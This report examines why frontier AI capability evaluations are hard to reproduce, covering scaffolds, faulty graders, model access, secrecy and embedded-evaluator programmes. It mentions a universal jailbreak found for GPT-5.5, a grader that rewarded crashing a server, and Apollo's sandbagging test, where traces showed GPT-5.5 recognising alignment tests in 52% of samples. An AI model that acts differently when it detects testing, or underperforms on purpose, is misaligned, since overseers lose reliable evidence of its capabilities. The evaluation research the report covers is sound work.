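The 22 benchmarks test ordinary agent work such as programming, web browsing and customer service. Hacking is missing because Hardy and colleagues needed at least three tasks per benchmark, and the second collection they used had only two from CyberGym, a hacking benchmark. The closest match to a dangerous capability evaluation is a set of four tasks from LAB-Bench, the biology benchmark that US AISI used in 2024.

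The scaffold estimates rest on two or three scaffolds per benchmark, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds in the main dataset ran on only one benchmark. Usually one scaffold was general-purpose and another was built for that benchmark. Two institutes that both use a simple ReAct loop would probably disagree less than these estimates suggest. However, the dataset includes many models of very different strength, which are easier to rank than a handful of leading models released within months of each other. Hardy and colleagues warn that reliability falls when models are close in strength, however good the benchmark is.

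They also count the reasoning-effort setting as part of the model, so GPT-5 at high effort and GPT-5 at minimal effort are two models. If one institute tests at high effort and another at medium, this analysis would treat their results as coming from different models and wouldn't count a difference between them as a disagreement.

The main gap in the analysis is that it doesn't include institutes as a source of variation. Two institutes may differ in their hardware, their access to a model, the staff who fix bugs and the rules for deciding which runs count. The formula has no separate terms for these differences, so their effects would be mixed in with the effects it does measure. Hardy and colleagues also couldn't separate luck from the peculiarities of a particular combination of model, task and scaffold, because repeated runs of the same combination were rare.

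### Broken tasks and faulty graders

Faults in the test itself are another source of disagreement, and their effect depends on whom they hurt:

| Fault | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| No model can complete the task | A task needs a website that the test environment can't reach | Lowers every score, leaves the ranking alone |
| The grader accepts a shortcut that some models find | CVE-Bench gave full marks for crashing a server | Can change the ranking |
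| The environment clashes with some scaffolds | Agents on SWE-Bench Pro V2 built a component with a different copy of Node from the grader's | Evaluators with different scaffolds get different scores |
| The grader rejects a correct answer | A parser extracts the wrong number | Hurts models that write answers in unusual ways |

Even a few faulty tasks can change a verdict. Suppose two evaluators believe they are running the same 40-task test, with a threshold of 20 solved tasks, but four tasks are impossible in the first evaluator's version. A model that solves 19 tasks in that version falls below the threshold. If the second evaluator has repaired the four tasks and the model also solves two of them, it scores 21 and crosses the threshold.

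If both evaluators leave faulty tasks in a test, their scores will agree and statistics won't reveal the faults, because an impossible task produces the same score as a very hard one. In December 2024, 22 of Cybench's 40 tasks went unsolved by any model, and the scores alone can't show whether any of those were broken. US AISI had already fixed bugs in some of the tasks, so an outsider who ran the public version would have used a slightly different test.

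Keller and colleagues' statistical model estimates the difficulty of each question, which can help identify suspicious ones. On GPQA-Diamond, the estimated difficulty for 22 language models was only weakly related to the difficulty that the question writers had assigned. People and models may find different things hard, or the writers' labels may be wrong, and someone has to read the questions to find out.

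Harbor Index, the second collection in Hardy and colleagues' study, went through that kind of checking. Its creators reduced over 6,000 candidate tasks to 82 by filtering for difficulty and then using AI audits and human reviewers to remove or repair faulty tasks. Because the difficulty filter also removed tasks, the drop to 82 doesn't show how many were faulty. Even so, when an automatic grader failed a solution that a separate judge found correct, Hardy and colleagues counted it as a success.

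### Which parts have evaluators measured?

For hacking tests, evaluators have measured some of these sources well and others hardly at all:

| Source of disagreement | Evidence from hacking tests |
|---|---|
| Luck over attempts | About 0.8 points for the new Sonnet on Cybench in 2024, with ten attempts per task |
| Choice of tasks | About 6.6 points in the same test |
| Repeat by the same institute | Average success rates moved by 0 to 3.3 points for four models |
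| Budget | UK AISI's curves of success against tokens, with recent models |
| Scaffold | Changes of prompt and tools in July 2025, with two fairly weak models |
| Scaffolds that suit some models better | o1's trouble with tool calls in 2024, without a controlled comparison |
| Institute | Three institutes ran tests in July 2025, but the report doesn't give results for each |

On autonomy, METR has measured how much its own choices change a time horizon, but not how much using another group's tasks and human testers would change it. In biology, the two novice trials of February 2026 differed in too many ways at once to tell how much each difference contributed to the gap between their results.

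The 2024 tests have the same weakness. The tasks, scaffold details and institute all changed together, and no statistical method can separate their effects afterwards. The smallest fix would have been for each institute to run the other's tasks as well. If US AISI had found Sonnet ahead on the UK's tasks, the choice of tasks would have been the likely cause of the reversal. If it had found o1 ahead there too, the cause would more likely have been how each institute set up the models.

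A full experiment would be "crossed", which means that every institute runs every model on every task with every scaffold. One version might look like this:

- **Six models**, from mediocre to leading, including two or three of similar strength.
- **Forty hacking tasks** of several kinds, which someone has checked for faults.
- **Three scaffolds**: a shared simple one, one built for the tasks and each developer's own.
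- **Three institutes**, each of which sets up the tests separately from the same written instructions.
- **Five attempts** at each combination, so that the analysis can separate luck from everything else.

That comes to 10,800 attempts. UK AISI's most expensive attempts with 50 million tokens cost under $60 each, so computing would cost at most about $650,000, and probably much less because many attempts would end early. The same runs would also show how the results depend on the budget.

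The analysis would be the same as Hardy and colleagues', with extra terms for the institute and its interactions. A large institute term would mean that some institutes get higher scores from every model, which matters for thresholds. A large model × institute term would mean that institutes rank the models differently. If both were near zero, readers could compare scores from different institutes as long as the tasks, scaffold and budget matched.

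Three institutes and six models would give a rough but usable estimate of the model × institute variance, with a 95% interval from about half to three times the estimate. Three institutes would be too few for a useful estimate of the institute variance itself, which would be based on only three values and have an interval from about a quarter to 40 times the estimate. If all ten members of the international network took part, that interval would narrow to between half and a little over three times the estimate. To save money, most members could run only the shared scaffold, and the analysis would still work as long as enough models and tasks overlapped.

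## What stops an outsider from repeating a test, and what has been tried?

The main obstacle to the crossed experiment is access to models and tasks, not money. Every institute would need the same models, tasks and scaffolds, but developers decide who may test an unreleased model, and evaluators keep many of their tasks secret. To repeat even one published test, an outsider may need a near-identical version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure, from the exact prompts to the marking scheme, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum says this is "often difficult to achieve".

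### Getting hold of the same model

A developer keeps adjusting a model until release and saves versions, called checkpoints, along the way. UK AISI's two results for Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones came from different checkpoints. Someone who repeated the first test on the second checkpoint couldn't have told whether a higher score was due to changes to the model, luck or their own set-up.

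Starting early doesn't solve this. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a model may change so much during a month of testing that the results no longer describe the version the company releases. Starting after release is also a problem because companies replace their models, and an evaluator needs continued access to the old version to replicate an old result.

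Open-weight models largely avoid both problems. The institutes that tested Llama 3.1 in 2024 could all download the same files. But open-weight models trail the leading closed ones, so outsiders can most easily check results for less capable models.

Safeguards are another difference between versions. CAISI could switch to a version of GPT-5.5 that refused less, but most researchers have only the public one. They could try to bypass its safeguards. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that UK AISI's specialists found a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5, a single method that worked on all the harmful cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. But a capability score obtained this way also depends on the testers' skill at bypassing safeguards, so another team might get a different score from the same model.

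### Getting enough time

Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They estimate that evaluators with three weeks or less can find obvious problems but usually can't design new tests, build a suitable scaffold or rerun tests that failed for technical reasons. Some testers said in July 2026 that their time with new models had shrunk from weeks to days, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Testers also often share one connection to the model, with a cap on its use.

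A usage cap can matter as much as the number of days of access. UK AISI's set of 71 hacking tasks could use up to 17.75 billion tokens, with five attempts at each task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Finishing in a week would require about 29,000 tokens a second. At a tenth of that speed, the full set could take up to ten weeks, though many attempts would end early. A tester without that much time would have to drop tasks, allow fewer attempts or lower the token limit, and each of these changes can alter the score.

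Evaluators sometimes get much more time. METR analysed Anthropic's internal data over about 11 weeks for its November 2026 report on the pace of research there, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. But METR was studying the company's records and didn't have to finish before a product launch.

### Reasoning that only some testers can see

Many companies hide some or all of a model's reasoning. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has shared its models' reasoning with METR and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour.

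A test of GPT-5.5 shows what an evaluator can miss without the traces. Apollo Research tested whether the model would underperform on purpose when high scores might lead the developer to remove the skill or block the release. GPT-5.5 still answered almost everything correctly, so a second evaluator who saw only the answers would have concluded that it didn't hold back. But the traces contained moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised an alignment test in 52% of these samples, compared with 0% in a control version. The good behaviour may therefore not carry over to situations that look less like a test.

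Two evaluators can get different results when measuring the same behaviour if one test looks more artificial than the other, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators are left to work out how a model that knows it is being watched would behave elsewhere. OpenAI recommends that evaluators check for test recognition in every assessment and report how it affected their interpretation. That helps readers decide how far to trust a result, but it doesn't tell them what the model would have scored if it hadn't recognised the test.

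### What each level of access lets a tester find out

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels. Each combines a depth of access to the model with an amount of information about it:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | What a tester can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | "Black-box": send requests and read the output, possibly with the reasoning or from a version without refusals | Minimal: the standing instructions and tools, and the developer's assurances about its own tests | Obvious dangerous capabilities and weaknesses |
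| AL2 | "Grey-box": also see the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, look at some of its internal state, and train it further on the tester's own data | Substantial: the developer's test methods, sample sizes and error bars | More precise scores, and a better estimate of the most the model can do |
| AL3 | "White-box": full view of the model's internal workings, and further training towards any goal the tester chooses | Comprehensive: the design of the scaffold, full internal test reports and transcripts | Abilities that no prompt reveals, and whether the developer's own results hold up |

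They suggest AL1 for a minor update, AL2 for a significant jump in capability, and AL3 for a step change or when a release decision depends on the results.

Suppose a model picks the right option on a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. A black-box tester who estimates this rate by asking the question 100 times will typically be off by 4 or 5 percentage points, and would have to ask about 2,100 times to reduce the typical error to one point. A grey-box tester can read the 30% directly from the model's word probabilities. This works for short answers but not for a long hacking attempt, because success depends on thousands of choices. The tester would still have to run the attempt many times. For hacking, the more useful part of grey-box access is probably the ability to train the model further, since this can bring out skills that prompts miss.

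An outsider repeating a developer's test needs an unusual combination of shallow model access and comprehensive information. Black-box access is enough if the tester has the right checkpoint and the model doesn't refuse, but the tester also needs the scaffold and the full test reports, which come only with access level 3 (AL3). Charnock and colleagues treat model access, information and time as separate dimensions, so a developer could offer this combination. Deeper model access matters more to an evaluator looking for something the developer missed.

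OpenAI once gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. The attestation did not include what OpenAI had measured or how closely the results matched.

Developers have reasons to limit outsiders' access to their models. An outsider who can see word probabilities may be able to work out details of a model's size and design, and a leaked version without refusals could help attackers. Attackers also target evaluators. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its public-facing systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, having testers work on site and giving them accounts that expire.

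### Public tasks leak, and outsiders can't rerun private ones

Anyone can rerun a public benchmark, but later models may have seen its tasks in training. This may have inflated GPT-6 Astra's score on ExploitBench. Because of this risk, OpenAI's playbook advises evaluators to prefer private or newly written tasks. UK AISI kept most of its hacking tasks private in 2024 partly for the same reason, and its US counterpart never reran them.

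The most realistic hacking tests are dangerous to publish. A company asked EquiStamp, a firm that builds evaluations, for a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark. In the new version, models would have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Publishing the benchmark would give attackers the flaws, and reporting them to the software's makers would eventually ruin the test because they would be fixed. A second evaluator could repeat the test only if the first shared the flaws in secret and both ran it before then.

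Companies also keep some of the evidence behind a verdict secret. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's redactions to METR's November report make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details would show others how to develop AI faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. This argument is reasonable for training methods but weaker for details such as the number of attempts or the token limit in a test, which outsiders need and which would help a competitor little.

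As a partial solution, the STREAM standard for biology and chemistry reports allows someone trustworthy to see the secret material. Institutes could also swap private tasks, which would let them reproduce each other's tests without publishing anything. But each extra copy increases the chance of a leak, and the public would still have to take the institutes' word for the result.

### Testers who depend on the companies they test

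Companies give outsiders access to their private models voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side", Chan told Axios, adding that short testing windows and limited access both seem to result from this.

In October 2026, Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the negotiations said Anthropic had since become more open in them. The same month, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two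 also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which would reduce what evaluators learn whatever the reason for the dismissals.

Evaluators can also depend on AI companies for money. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies supply it with access and tokens. The consultancy Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic and will receive direct funding for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports on an open letter in which several evaluators called for embedded evaluators to have no other major business ties to the companies they assess.

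METR has publicly disagreed with a developer it relies on. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August risk report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can't tell whether METR would have been harsher about a company it didn't rely on, and a group that had lost its access wouldn't have seen the private data.

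### Shared software and written guidance

Shared software has been the most practical help so far. UK AISI's Inspect is a framework for writing and running evaluations, so one evaluator can give another the code for a test instead of a description of it. The international network adopted it for its second joint exercise, and METR moved its time-horizon tests from a framework called Vivaria to Inspect, then re-evaluated models there. But sharing code also spreads its faults, and an outsider using Inspect still needs the model, the private tasks and the tokens.

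Written guidance has grown quickly. CAISI's draft of January 2026 and the international network's first guidance document both cover the running of automated tests. Neither gives an outsider any access. OpenAI's playbook, published in May 2026, contributes a useful distinction between the claims a test can support:

| Claim | Set-up that OpenAI recommends |
|---|---|
| A model can do a certain kind of task | The strongest credible scaffold, with the tools and budget a capable user would have |
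| One model is better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, and either one shared scaffold or a fixed set chosen beforehand |
| Safeguards can withstand an attack | The strongest credible attack for the type of attacker in question |

Two evaluators may get different scores because they tested different claims, and readers can see this if each report states its claim. The playbook also recommends reporting the model version, reasoning setting, scaffold, safeguards, budget and number of attempts, and how the evaluator checked for cheating, refusals, leaked answers and broken tasks. If scores were still rising at the largest budget, the report should describe the result as a lower bound.

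OpenAI asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline with Codex, which would give outside evaluators a common point of comparison. This also lets the developer choose the baseline scaffold, although evaluators can add a stronger one.

An evaluator could follow the whole playbook without making the test repeatable, because the playbook calls for enough detail to understand the tasks, not the tasks themselves, and exempts confidential information. The playbook is also voluntary. It says reports should explain changes between evaluations, but OpenAI's later card for GPT-5.6 Sol changed GPT-5.5's score on The Last Ones without explaining why.

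The Frontier Model Forum calls for full documentation but says that assessors should receive only the minimum information necessary. It acknowledges that exact reproduction may not be feasible when a test relies on company secrets or on infrastructure the company can't share securely. It also notes that no technical standards exist for these evaluations, which makes different assessors' results hard to compare.

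According to Charnock and colleagues, companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. For most evaluations, the code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate, about four times as long as evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Reproducibility is also part of the code's standard for a rigorous evaluation. But the code doesn't define appropriate access in practical terms, except that it may be "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues wrote their three levels, AL1 to AL3, partly to make this clearer, and believe the levels correspond to those three standards.

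### What became of the September pledge

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match this. By the end of November, both companies had started programmes, but they differed a lot:

| Evaluator | Company | Task | Conditions |
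|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risk assessments | Six staff with company equipment and office space, and access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Review of the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing, among others | Early stage |
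| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or human control | Six staff for four months |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then monitoring | Can sample relevant checkpoints |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Study of models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

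At Anthropic, METR can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish its results. According to Reuters, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. This arrangement is close to what Amodei promised, but so far only METR has it.

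OpenAI's programme is narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access", and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. Apollo can't publish what it learns from those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may explain publicly how redactions and refused confirmations limit its conclusions.

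Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of groups but concluded on 28 November that the programme didn't meet Altman's commitment. On the published terms he is right, because access to selected colleagues, projects and dates isn't "employee-like".

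Whether outsiders can reproduce dangerous capability evaluations depends as much on the tasks they are given as on their access. OpenAI's first assessments concern alignment and safeguards, so none of them will check whether its cyber or biology results hold up. SecureBio's review at Anthropic does cover a dangerous capability, but reviewing a chapter is different from rerunning its tests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

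An embedded evaluator could in principle overcome most of the obstacles to repeating a developer's test. It could run the same checkpoint with the same scaffold, switch off the safeguards, read the model's reasoning and use tasks that are kept inside the company. Readers would still have to trust the evaluator's account. The best check on it would be a second embedded team working separately on the same question, but neither company had announced one by the end of November.
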